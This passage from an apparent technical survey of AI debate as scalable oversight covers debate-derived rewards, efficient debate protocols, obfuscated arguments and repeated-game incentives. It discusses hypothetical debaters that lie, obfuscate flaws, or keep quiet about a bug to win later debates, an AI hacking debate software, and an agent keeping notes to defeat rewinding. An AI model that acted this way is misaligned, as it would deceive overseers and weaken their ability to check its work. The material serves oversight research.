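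If π always gives one fixed treatment in each state, a single disagreement with the clinician sets the weight of the whole run to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that such a policy agreed with clinicians at 80% of steps, independently at each step. It would match a complete run of 13 steps about 5.5% of the time. The test set held 15% of the patients, or about 2,800, so the estimate would rest on roughly 150 of them, with about nine deaths. Small differences between estimates based on so few patients mean little. Policies that often depart from what clinicians did are the hardest to evaluate this way, including those that might be better.

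### Six features or the full state

To measure how much the judge loses by seeing so few features, Sukovic and Radanovic trained a second judge that saw all 44 and used its preferences as reward instead of the debates. They then checked how often each resulting policy valued the clinician's treatment at least as highly as the random alternative.

The two kinds of feedback led to similar levels of agreement with the clinicians. Estimated performance was similar too, although the policies trained by the judge with the full state seemed to gain an advantage as λ rose. Limiting the debaters to two features each, or 9% of the state, gave policies with comparable performance.

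This is probably the most useful result for oversight. A judge who reads six well-chosen facts can apparently give feedback almost as good as one who reads everything, at least when the full state is a list of 44 numbers. An overseer of the billing agent would need the same to hold for thousands of lines of code. Both judges in the comparison were also neural networks, which can easily read 44 numbers. Debate would help human judges more, because they find that difficult, but the study didn't include any.

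### Resistance to refutation

The researchers also tested the debaters themselves, in 1,000 debates about pairs of treatments with known labels. For comparison, they trained a third kind of debater, the isolated debater, which learned to pick convincing features without facing an opponent. They then trained an adversary for each of the three kinds, solely to make the judge prefer the wrong treatment.

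| Who chose the features | How often the judge preferred the clinician's treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody: six random features | 65% |
| One debater, arguing for the clinician's treatment unopposed | Nearly 90% |
| Self-play or max-min debater and its adversary, three each | About 85% |
| Isolated debater and its adversary, three each | 38% |

The figure of nearly 90% is weaker evidence about debate than the other two, because the experimenters told the debater which treatment was right and nobody replied. The isolated debater was also persuasive under those conditions, but when its adversary replied, the judge abandoned the right answer in most cases. Having to reveal all three of its features first doesn't seem to explain this, because the isolated debater did even worse when the researchers let it alternate with the adversary.

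Training against an opponent therefore made a large difference (85% compared with 38%), but the choice between self-play and max-min training made hardly any. With only four features in total, the judge's accuracy on random evidence was about 59%, and the debaters' results followed the same pattern as with six.

Sukovic and Radanovic also compared the debaters with SHAP, a common method that explains a model's output by assigning each input feature a numerical share of it. When the judge saw the six features with the largest shares, its accuracy was about 70%. This suggests that the features that most influence a policy's decision are not necessarily the best evidence for it.

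The 85% may not carry over to the debates that supplied the reward. In the test, the wrong treatment was random and often obviously poor, whereas the baseline policy's proposals should be sensible. The appendix describes a version of the data in which the alternative differs from the clinician's treatment by at most one dose level of each drug. Judges found these pairs the hardest to tell apart.

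### Reward relative to a baseline, without memory

In this design, the judge compares the agent's treatment with the baseline policy's rather than rating it on its own. If both treatments are bad, the less bad one still earns +5. If the baseline already proposes the best treatment, the agent earns 0 by agreeing and can earn more only by proposing an alternative that persuades the judge. A designer therefore needs a good baseline, but a good baseline also makes any disagreement harder to judge. For the billing agent, the baseline might be an older coding agent, and winning a debate would show only that the billing agent's edit looked better to the judge than the older agent's.

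Each debate also starts without any record of earlier ones. The judge receives six features and two treatments, but not its verdict on the same patient four hours earlier. The debaters receive the current state but not the earlier arguments. A patient's history enters only through a few features that accumulate over time, such as the total fluid given. This keeps each debate independent of earlier arguments and verdicts, but it also prevents a debater from pointing out that the agent's treatment contradicts one successfully defended earlier. Sukovic and Radanovic suggest that future work could let debaters cite earlier parts of a run as evidence.

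They also acknowledge that suitable arguments are hard to define in other fields. In this experiment, the evidence was a fixed list of true measurements. They suggest that debaters in text tasks could present sentences, paragraphs or references, but the judge would then also have to consider whether each piece is accurate and relevant.

### Later uses of debate as reward

Since then, researchers seem to have used debate verdicts as reward only for single outputs, with some changes to the design.

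In the mathematics experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used the verdict as the reward, with no environment reward mixed in. The judge decided whether the solution was correct, so no baseline was necessary. It voted eight times on each debate, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This preserves some information about how close the verdict was, which the payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 discard. Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge became exploitable sooner, and that an additional round of debate could make up for this. Elasky and colleagues, who used debate without training, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position and that rebuttals made no difference.

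*Debate as Reward* (2026) applies a looser form of debate to research ideas. Four copies of one language model act as moderator, analyst, critic and evaluator. The evaluator then accepts or rejects the idea, which gives a binary reward. The copies do not learn, so none becomes better at winning. When the researchers removed or changed roles, the discussion made the reward more accurate only if one role still broke the idea into parts and another still weighed the whole discussion at the end. Adding participants did not reliably help.

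## Checking a long run with few human judgements

The company can replace 200 separate verdicts with a single debate about the billing agent's finished run, but the record is too long for the judge to read. Theorists have designed debates in which the judge checks only one step, or a small sample, and relies on the debaters to find the step that matters. The designs differ in how much the debaters must compute and in the assumptions about the run that each design requires.

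### Halving a deterministic process

Irving and colleagues described the simplest design. It works for a deterministic process, in which each state completely determines the next. As an illustration, take a program that adds up 1,024 invoices one by one, so that its state after each step is the running total. Alice states a final total and Bob disputes it. They continue as follows:

1. Alice states the total after 512 steps.
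2. Bob says which half contains the error. If the total after 512 steps is wrong, he names the first half. If it is right, he names the second.
3. Alice states the total in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and they go on until one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step, which is a single addition.

Because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, this takes ten rounds. If Alice's only mistake is at step 700, Bob names steps 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on down to step 700. Lying about the midpoints doesn't help Alice. The debaters agree on the total at the start of every disputed stretch and disagree on it at the end, so the disagreement must begin at some step in between. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a million steps need 20.

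Bob can choose correctly only if he knows the right total at each midpoint, so he has to be able to run the whole process himself.

### Why halving fails with chance events

Agents rarely work in a deterministic setting. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and network connections fail unpredictably. Irving and colleagues pointed out that halving does not work in nondeterministic settings.

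Suppose the process is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob cannot show that either half of the report is false, because 50 heads in a row are possible. After the last round, the judge sees a single toss that landed heads, which is plausible. But the probability of the whole report is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Alice can therefore choose every chance event to suit her case without stating an impossible step.

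Irving and colleagues considered three remedies:

- The question could include the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" events. The process is then deterministic again, but the debaters would have to work out exactly what follows from that seed. They could probably not learn this, especially in a chaotic environment.
- Bob could point to a quantity that develops implausibly, such as the share of heads. Irving and colleagues doubted that a suitable quantity always exists.
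- Bob could present a second plausible series of events that leads to a different answer. A dishonest Bob could attack a fair sample in the same way.

They left the problem open. For the billing agent, it affects forecasts more than records. In a debate at action 12, a debater who simulates the remaining 188 actions can make them all turn out lucky or all unlucky.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dealt with chance events and also reduced the honest debater's work. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computation. The dishonest debater should still lose, even with unlimited computing power.

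The version without chance events has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the complete transcript of the process.
2. Bob names one step as wrong, together with the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks that one step.

For a process of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater that do not see each other's answers, which makes a lie harder to keep up. In a debate about the finished billing run, Bob could name action 12, and the judge would look only at that edit and the files it affects.

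The version with chance events treats human judgement itself as random, as if the judge picked a person at random and asked her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews studies on caffeine and learning. One of the many questions along the way is whether a particular study has a clear flaw, and people may disagree. At each step, the debate proceeds like this:

1. Alice states the probability p that the answer is yes, given the earlier steps that matter. To find p, she simulates many human answers and takes the average.
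2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is at most p, the answer at this step is yes, and otherwise it is no.
3. Bob makes his own estimate of the probability. If it is too far from p, he stops the debate.
4. When Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice loses if their share of yes answers is too far from p, and otherwise she wins.
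5. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides who wins.

The result in step 2 is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can choose the outcome alone. This solves the problem with the 100 coins. If Alice states a probability of 1/2 for each toss, she can no longer make every toss land heads. If she states a probability near 1, Bob stops the debate and a sample of tosses proves her wrong.

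The theorem for this version requires that small errors in the human answers do not add up too much. Let M be the procedure under debate, O the human answers and O′ any slightly different set of answers. For every input x, M has to satisfy

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K × max over z |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|

where z runs over the questions that M can ask people. If no answer's probability changes by more than 1%, for example, the probability of the final result changes by less than K%. Taking the average of many answers satisfies this with a small K. Asking whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

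There are further conditions:

- M must say yes with a probability above 2/3 when yes is correct, and below 1/3 when no is correct.
- The debaters must be able to predict human answers accurately.
- People must be able to check the whole transcript in principle, even if that would take them far too long.

Under these conditions, an honest Alice with a correct claim wins at least 3/5 of the time. If Alice's claim is false and Bob is honest, she wins at most 2/5 of the time, whatever strategy she uses. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

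The number of human judgements grows with K² and does not depend on T. Every procedure of T steps satisfies the condition with some K of about the size of T, but the method reduces the number of judgements only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 14 for 200 actions.

A constant number can still be very large. In the published proof, the judge's sample has 192 × d² × ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million. Such constants are often much larger than a practical system would need. The researchers used different constants when they checked the theorem with the proof software Lean.

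### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out a full transcript takes a lot of work. The debaters in the halving protocol avoid this by narrowing the debate to the disputed part. A debate in ordinary language could do the same, with Alice breaking her claim into parts and Bob choosing which part to attack. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of this approach, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can break a false claim into parts in such a way that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it.

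*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can use a fast test to find that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To pick a range that does, Bob would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If he guesses, and Alice's claim is false for one range in ten in each of six rounds, he finds the flaw in one debate in a million on average.

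Something similar could happen with the billing software. The invoice totals are wrong, so both debaters know there is a bug. Alice defends each part of a very large change, and Bob cannot find the faulty part. If he picks a sound part, the judge will side with Alice. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the transcript to contain every step a person would need to check it, so Bob can go through all of them. The transcript for the prime number claim would be impossibly long.

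### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a different answer, which keeps the zooming in. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. They call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability gives the same answer as hers.
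2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and a rule fixed in advance combines the results into an answer to the question. This gives a reward for the round.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
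6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The reward in round k is

r_k = ρ^(−k) × a × (m − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability and m is 1 if the draw in step 4 leads to yes and 0 if it leads to no. Alice's statement a is −1 for "too high", +1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". Bob receives −r_k, so the game is zero-sum. The rounds count down to k = 0, and the factor ρ, explained below, makes later rewards larger.

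Suppose Bob first gives a 90% chance that the billing software works, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said "too high", she can expect to gain −1 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.3, multiplied by the factor for that round. If she said "too low", she can expect to lose the same amount.

Obfuscation no longer gains Alice much. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and her reward is small. An honest Alice who knows all the answers can do better. If Bob underrates her claim, he has to underrate some of the subclaims too, and she can pick an underrated one each round until the last, where the reward is largest.

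### Stability and the guarantee

For an honest Alice to win, Bob must not be able to hide a large error in many tiny ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call the condition *ρ-stability*:

P[conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × (largest chance that any single subclaim is wrong)

This has to hold no matter how the errors coincide. Their example is the claim that a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

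With d rounds of zooming in, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. In any equilibrium of this game (a Stackelberg equilibrium), Alice therefore answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided her arguments are stable and answerable on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

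The stability condition is demanding. With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees at least 95% correct answers only if stability fails on no more than one question in 25,600. The guarantee holds only on average, so the verdict on a particular question can be wrong.

The computation Bob's strategy needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy exists. It constructs the strategy by a method that needs the correct answers, so no developer could use that method, and training would have to find the strategy another way. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, much as in the max-min training of the sepsis debaters.

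An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun, three of the co-authors, found and corrected. The results above are from the corrected version of July 2026.

If an argument is unstable, a false claim still loses, but a true one may lose as well. This is the better kind of failure for an overseer, because she would reject some good work but would not accept bad work.

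### When one wrong action spoils the run

Stability is a natural condition when many studies support the same conclusion, but it fits a series of actions much less well. The claim "all 200 actions were acceptable" is false if even one was unacceptable. If each action has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong in the same run, the claim is certain to be false, so ρ is 200.

Repeatedly halving the run doesn't help. Claiming that a stretch is sound means claiming that both of its halves are, so ρ = 2 in each round. A run of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds, and the factors multiply to 1,024, the same as the number of steps. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2,048, which would be very hard to learn from.

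The UK's AI Security Institute lists this among the unsolved difficulties. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, points out that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. For example, a system might misinterpret the task at the start and then collect plenty of good evidence for the wrong thing. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, knows the correct answer at such points, which the agenda calls unrealistic for debates in natural language. At action 12 of the billing run, Bob would already have to know that decimal fractions are a mistake.

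The agenda suggests two directions. Accidental mistakes probably do less damage than deliberate ones, so a weaker form of stability might be enough to rule out the deliberate ones. Researchers might also borrow from error correction, which engineers use to build reliable computers from unreliable parts.

A designer can already use a simple form of the second idea. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, which doesn't have to go through all 200 actions. She could argue that the software works because a program compared every old invoice total with the new one and found no difference. Her conclusion about the totals then depends on the comparison being sound, and action 12 cannot make it wrong without being noticed. The comparison would not cover other harm, such as a deleted backup or a leaked password.

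More checks help only if they do not share the same flaw. UK AISI warn that evidence from an AI system can look independent when it all comes from one source. In the billing example, all tests passed after action 12. If the agent wrote those tests and they also use the new number format, 50 passing tests may provide little more evidence than one.

### New protocols in 2026

Several protocols from 2026 are simpler or need fewer assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the estimates with random checks. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors among them, which gives the same ρ as before. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can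 judge.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a method by claiming that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of her 66 claims about individual papers must be false, so checking one at random finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

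Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. A complete check of three levels with 99 subclaims each would take about 970,000 judgements. The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee covers each individual question and because honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does.

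The paper also proves that a protocol that can use human judgement only through questions and answers needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find a flaw reliably, counting those that Bob simulates for himself. So if any one of 200 actions can spoil a run, better debate rules cannot bring the total number of judgements much below 200.

That limit is not a serious problem for the billing agent, because Bob can examine 200 actions himself and bring only the suspicious one to the judge, as in doubly-efficient debate. It becomes an obstacle when the run has billions of steps, or when judging a single action requires a huge argument.

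The judge's reading time also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures it by the smallest number of bits of the transcript that she must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that very few can be enough even for complex tasks.

All the protocols above assume that at least one debater plays honestly, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same untrustworthy model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols that use a single AI system instead of two debaters. They work for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The paper also cites a proof that no such protocol can work for all computations.

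*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach more efficient. The judge saves a snapshot of the AI system and restores it before each new question, so the system cannot adjust its answer to what she has already asked. If the result stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers change, the number of judgements she needs is proportional to 1/ε. In a small experiment with a handwritten-digit classifier in place of human judgement, the protocol needed about 76 of the classifier's answers, whereas running the largest computation directly took 67 million.

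If one wrong action can spoil a run, the run is not robust in this sense. One action in 200 is 0.5%, so ε would have to be below 0.5%, and the judge would again need hundreds of answers. Rewinding also fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere that the judge does not restore. A coding agent that can write files or send messages has many such places.

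## Deciding whether successive debates can be treated as separate games

A company that holds 200 debates about its billing agent has to decide whether the debaters may consult records of earlier debates, and whether to train them on single debates or on whole series, which would take much longer. Irving and colleagues claimed that information from past debates does not change optimal play. If they are right, the company can leave out the records and train on single debates. They support the claim with a one-sentence argument and no proof. A weaker version of the claim is true, but debates about an agent's actions often fail to meet its conditions.

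### What memory cannot change

Suppose Alice and Bob play the same zero-sum game T times. After each round both see what happened, and each wants the largest total payoff. Let v be the value of a single round, counted as Alice's payoff. In a single round, Alice has an optimal strategy x that earns her at least v on average whatever Bob does. Bob has an optimal strategy y that holds her to at most v. Two things then follow:

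- Every equilibrium of the T rounds gives Alice an expected total of exactly T × v.
- At every point that play can actually reach in such an equilibrium, the debaters' strategies for the next round form an equilibrium of the single round.

If Alice plays x afresh in every round, she expects at least v each time, even if Bob bases his choices on all earlier rounds. Bob can hold her to v each time by playing y. The value of the whole series is therefore T × v, and every equilibrium yields this total because the game is zero-sum.

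The proof for the single rounds has three steps:

1. Take any point that play can reach, with k rounds left. Alice must expect exactly k × v from there on. If she expected less, she would gain by switching to x for the remaining rounds. If she expected more, Bob would gain by switching to y.
2. Once the next round is over, she must expect (k − 1) × v for the same reason. The next round itself is therefore worth v to her.
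3. Suppose Bob had a choice in that round that pushed her below v. He could make it and then play y to the end, which would bring her total below k × v. In an equilibrium he can't gain by deviating, so no such choice exists. The same reasoning with the signs reversed applies to Alice.

The proof also works with a discount factor, provided both debaters have the same one.

In matching pennies, a simple example, each player secretly picks heads or tails, and Alice wins if the two match. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose as if by tossing a fair coin. Over n rounds they need a fresh toss each time, because a player who reused old tosses would become predictable. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) reports that even in an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, each player's strategy needs at least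 (1 − ε)n bits of randomness. For 200 rounds and ε = 0.05, that is at least 190 coin tosses.

### What memory can gain from a mistake

Irving and colleagues went further and claimed that a strategy of treating each game as separate weakly dominates any equilibrium of the series. A small invented game shows that this is too strong. The numbers are Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are their negatives.

| | Bob: column one | Bob: column two | Bob: column three |
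|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: row one** | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Alice: row two** | −1 | +1 | +3 |

We can think of the rows as Alice's two lines of argument and the columns as Bob's possible replies. Column three is a mistake for Bob, since column one is never worse for him and sometimes better. The value of the game is 0. Alice can guarantee it only by choosing each row half the time, which gives her 0 on average against columns one and two, and 2 against column three.

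Now suppose they play twice, and Alice can use one of two strategies. With the separate strategy, she mixes the rows evenly in both rounds. The adaptive strategy is the same, except that if Bob plays column three in round one, she plays row two for certain in round two.

| Bob's play in the two rounds | Alice's total, separate strategy | Alice's total, adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Column one or two both times | 0 | 0 |
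| Column three both times | 4 | 5 |
| Column three, then column one | 2 | 1 |

The adaptive strategy earns more than the separate strategy if Bob repeats his mistake, so the separate strategy does not weakly dominate it. No other strategy that ignores the past weakly dominates it either. Such a strategy would have to guarantee a total of at least 0, and the only one that does is the separate strategy, an even mix in both rounds.

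The adaptive strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. Bob can exploit it only by blundering in round one, which loses him 2 on average, and then playing column one, which wins back 1, so he would do better not to blunder.

No strategy with memory can *guarantee* more than separate play does, but memory can still earn more against an opponent who makes mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts that an earlier paper had conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, and that Ganzfried and Sandholm then found ways to do it safely. Their methods rely on gift strategies, their term for an opponent's mistaken strategies that let a player earn more than the value of the game while playing an equilibrium strategy. In the example, Bob's blunder gives Alice 2 more than the value on average, and playing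 row two afterwards puts only 1 of that at risk.

A player can also accept a small, fixed risk from the start. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), a player begins with a strategy whose worst case is known and may depart from it only within a set budget. The budget also limits moves made only to learn how the opponent plays. With a budget of 0.2 per round, Alice could choose row two 60% of the time, which would lower her worst case from 0 to −0.2 and raise what she earns whenever Bob blunders from 2 to 2.2.

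Trained debaters make mistakes, so records of earlier debates may well affect who wins. The records could help the judge if an honest debater uses them to prepare refutations of false claims the opponent tends to repeat, but they could hurt if a liar uses them to find false claims the opponent usually fails to challenge.

### Three conditions

The proof relies on three conditions:

- **The totals are zero-sum.** Whatever one debater gains over the whole series, the other loses. This would no longer hold if, to take an example from Irving and colleagues, an AI system hacked the debate software so that both debaters won forever. The total must also be a sum of the separate payoffs. If the company rewarded only whoever won most of ten debates, a debater who was behind would have a reason to gamble, as Go players do when they start a large fight.
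- **The game stays the same.** Alice can play x again and again because the same game keeps coming back. A judge whose trust in a debater depends on earlier debates would already change it.
- **Neither debater has lasting private knowledge.** Otherwise Alice's choices in one round could show Bob something that helps him in the next.

The result also describes only equilibrium play, which debaters who are still learning have not reached.

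The zero-sum debates that trained the sepsis debaters met all three conditions, since each patient's state was drawn at random and both debaters saw all of it. The debates about the billing software do not meet all three, because each winning edit changes the code for later debates.

### When one debate affects the next

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, founded the theory of series like this. In his model, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, there are finitely many states and choices, and each round carries some chance that the series ends. A discount factor has the same effect on the calculation: γ = 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of stopping after each round. The value V(s) of a series that starts in state s satisfies

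V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

Here a and b are Alice's and Bob's choices, r is Alice's payoff in this round, and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states. The brackets contain one number for each pair of choices, and "val" is the value of the one-round game with those numbers as payoffs. So the debaters play a single round whose payoffs already include the value of the next state.

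*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a short proof for a series of fixed length. Alice plays an optimal strategy for the bracketed game now, then an optimal strategy for the rest of the series. This guarantees her the value, and Bob can hold her to it in the same way. With a discount factor, both debaters have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, while with a fixed number of rounds they also need to know how many are left. A debater at action 13 would therefore need to know the current code, but not who won the debate at action 12 or how.

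Separate play remains optimal if the debaters' choices don't influence the next state. The last term of the equation is then the same for every pair of choices, and adding the same number to every payoff changes a game's value but not its optimal strategies. Requiring the game to stay the same is therefore stricter than necessary, since games may differ from round to round as long as the debaters can't influence which one comes next. A company that draws each topic at random from old runs meets this weaker condition, but a company that debates each action of a live run usually doesn't.

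To see what can go wrong, suppose Alice always criticises the billing agent's edits and Bob always defends them. At action 12, Alice notices the rounding problem. If she points it out, the agent corrects the edit and the judge scores a draw, so her payoff is 0. If she keeps quiet, she loses the debate, her payoff is −1, and the flawed edit goes into the code. The code is then easier to attack, so Alice wins 65% of later debates and loses 35%, for an expected payoff of 0.3 per debate.

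If the series goes on indefinitely, the later edge is worth

0.3γ + 0.3γ² + 0.3γ³ + … = 0.3γ / (1 − γ)

This exceeds the loss of 1 when 0.3γ > 1 − γ, which means γ > 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

| γ | Value of the later edge | Net gain from keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 28.7 |

A run of 200 actions has only 188 left after action 12, but with γ = 0.99 the edge would still be worth about 25. Without discounting, keeping quiet benefits the critic if at least four more debates follow. The critic, whose job is to find errors, would then have a strong reason to let them through. Every debate in this example is zero-sum, so the zero-sum rule alone does not protect the company.

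One way to remove this incentive is to reward Alice for each debate only by its own verdict, much as MONA does with an agent's steps. The company could also assign the roles of critic and defender at random before every debate. Alice would then be as likely to defend the flawed code as to attack it, so her expected edge would be 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, and she would lose 1 by keeping quiet and expect to gain nothing in return.

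Assigning seats at random also works more generally. If the debaters are equally able and know the same things, then before the draw every state is worth 0 to both of them. The last term in Shapley's equation disappears, so playing each debate separately is optimal again. But the company has to redraw the seats after each debate. If it drew them only once, at the start of the run, Alice would still know at action 12 that she would be the critic at action 13. The draw also can't remove an advantage that belongs to a particular debater, such as a better memory of the code.

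Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies for the advantage of speaking first or second in a single debate. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, but that would not help here because the advantage comes from being the critic. They could hold each debate twice, swapping seats the second time, which would help but would double the judge's reading. The judge could also award compensating points, like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go. In a series, those points would have to change with the code, since the critic's advantage is 0 before action 12 and 0.3 after it.

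Measuring seat advantages may also help show whether a debate is far from finding the truth. In Kovařík and Carey's simplified model, the debater who argues second gains an amount equal to the distance between the two answers. They therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from finding the truth if reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot. The company could also track the critic's win rate over the billing agent's run, since a steady rise may mean that errors are building up in the code.

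### Long-run averages and the Big Match

A debater can ignore how earlier debates went if payoffs are discounted or the number of debates is fixed, but not if the company ranks debaters by their average payoff over a very long deployment with no fixed end. The standard example of a game where this history matters is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957.

In an invented debate version of the game, Bob either argues honestly or lies in each round, and Alice either accepts his case or demands a full audit. If she accepts, she finds out afterwards whether he lied. An audit settles that round and all later ones.

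| | Bob lies | Bob argues honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands an audit** | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| **Alice accepts** | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

With a discount factor, Alice can secure an average of 1/2 without remembering anything. Solving Shapley's equation for this game shows that she should demand an audit with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in every round. For γ = 0.99, this is about 1%. The probability falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 she would never demand an audit, so Bob could lie every time.

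If only the long-run average counts, no strategy that ignores Bob's record guarantees Alice more than 0. Suppose her chance of demanding an audit depends only on the round number. Bob can then calculate the chance that she will demand one in any later round. He argues honestly until that chance is tiny, then lies every time. If she demanded an audit while he was honest, she gets 0 forever. If she did not, she will almost certainly accept all his lies. Yet the state of the game stays the same in the second case, however often he lies, because no audit has taken place.

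In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy for Alice that does use the record. As Renault presents it, she demands an audit with probability

1 / (m + M + 1)²

where m is the number of rounds in which Bob was honest minus the number in which he lied, and M is a fixed positive whole number. With M = 9, the probability is 1% at the start. It rises to 4% when Bob's lies outnumber his honest rounds by five, and to 100% when they outnumber them by nine. If his honest rounds are ahead by ten, it falls to 0.25%. Bob can therefore profit from lying only by making an audit more likely. With a large enough M, Alice can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as she likes, provided the series is long enough.

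Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, announced that every stochastic game with finitely many states and choices has a value even without discounting. Later work examined how much a player has to remember. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, report that a strategy based only on the round number, or only on a finite memory, is worthless in the Big Match. They showed that a player who has both can do well if the memory is private.

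If the opponent can see the memory, the player needs more of it. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, proved that no finite number of public memory states is enough in the Big Match, but that in every stochastic game a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds is enough. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would double the number of states. The player has to update this memory partly at random, because in the Big Match a fixed, unchanging update rule would need a number of states proportional to the number of rounds.

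A company can avoid the difficulty by training with a discount factor or a fixed number of debates. If it instead ranks debaters by their long-run average, it can't expect them to play well without their records.

### When one debater knows something the other does not

The remaining condition is that no player has lasting private knowledge. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the relevant theory as the study of players who repeat the same game but know different things about it. The theory began in the early 1960s, when Aumann and Maschler wrote reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, 2015).

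One of its basic examples fits a debate well. Suppose the judge has a permanent weakness, either for impressive numbers or for quotations from experts, and both are equally likely. Alice knows which it is and Bob does not. In each debate Alice relies on one kind of argument, and Bob prepares a reply to one kind. She scores 1 if she uses the judge's weakness and Bob has prepared for the other kind. Otherwise she scores 0. Her payoffs are then

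| | Bob prepares for quotations | Bob prepares for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses numbers** | 1 if the weakness is numbers, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| **Alice uses quotations** | 0 | 1 if the weakness is quotations, otherwise 0 |

As matrices, these are diag(1, 0) for one weakness and diag(0, 1) for the other. Bob knows Alice's strategy and sees which arguments she uses, but he doesn't see the verdicts.

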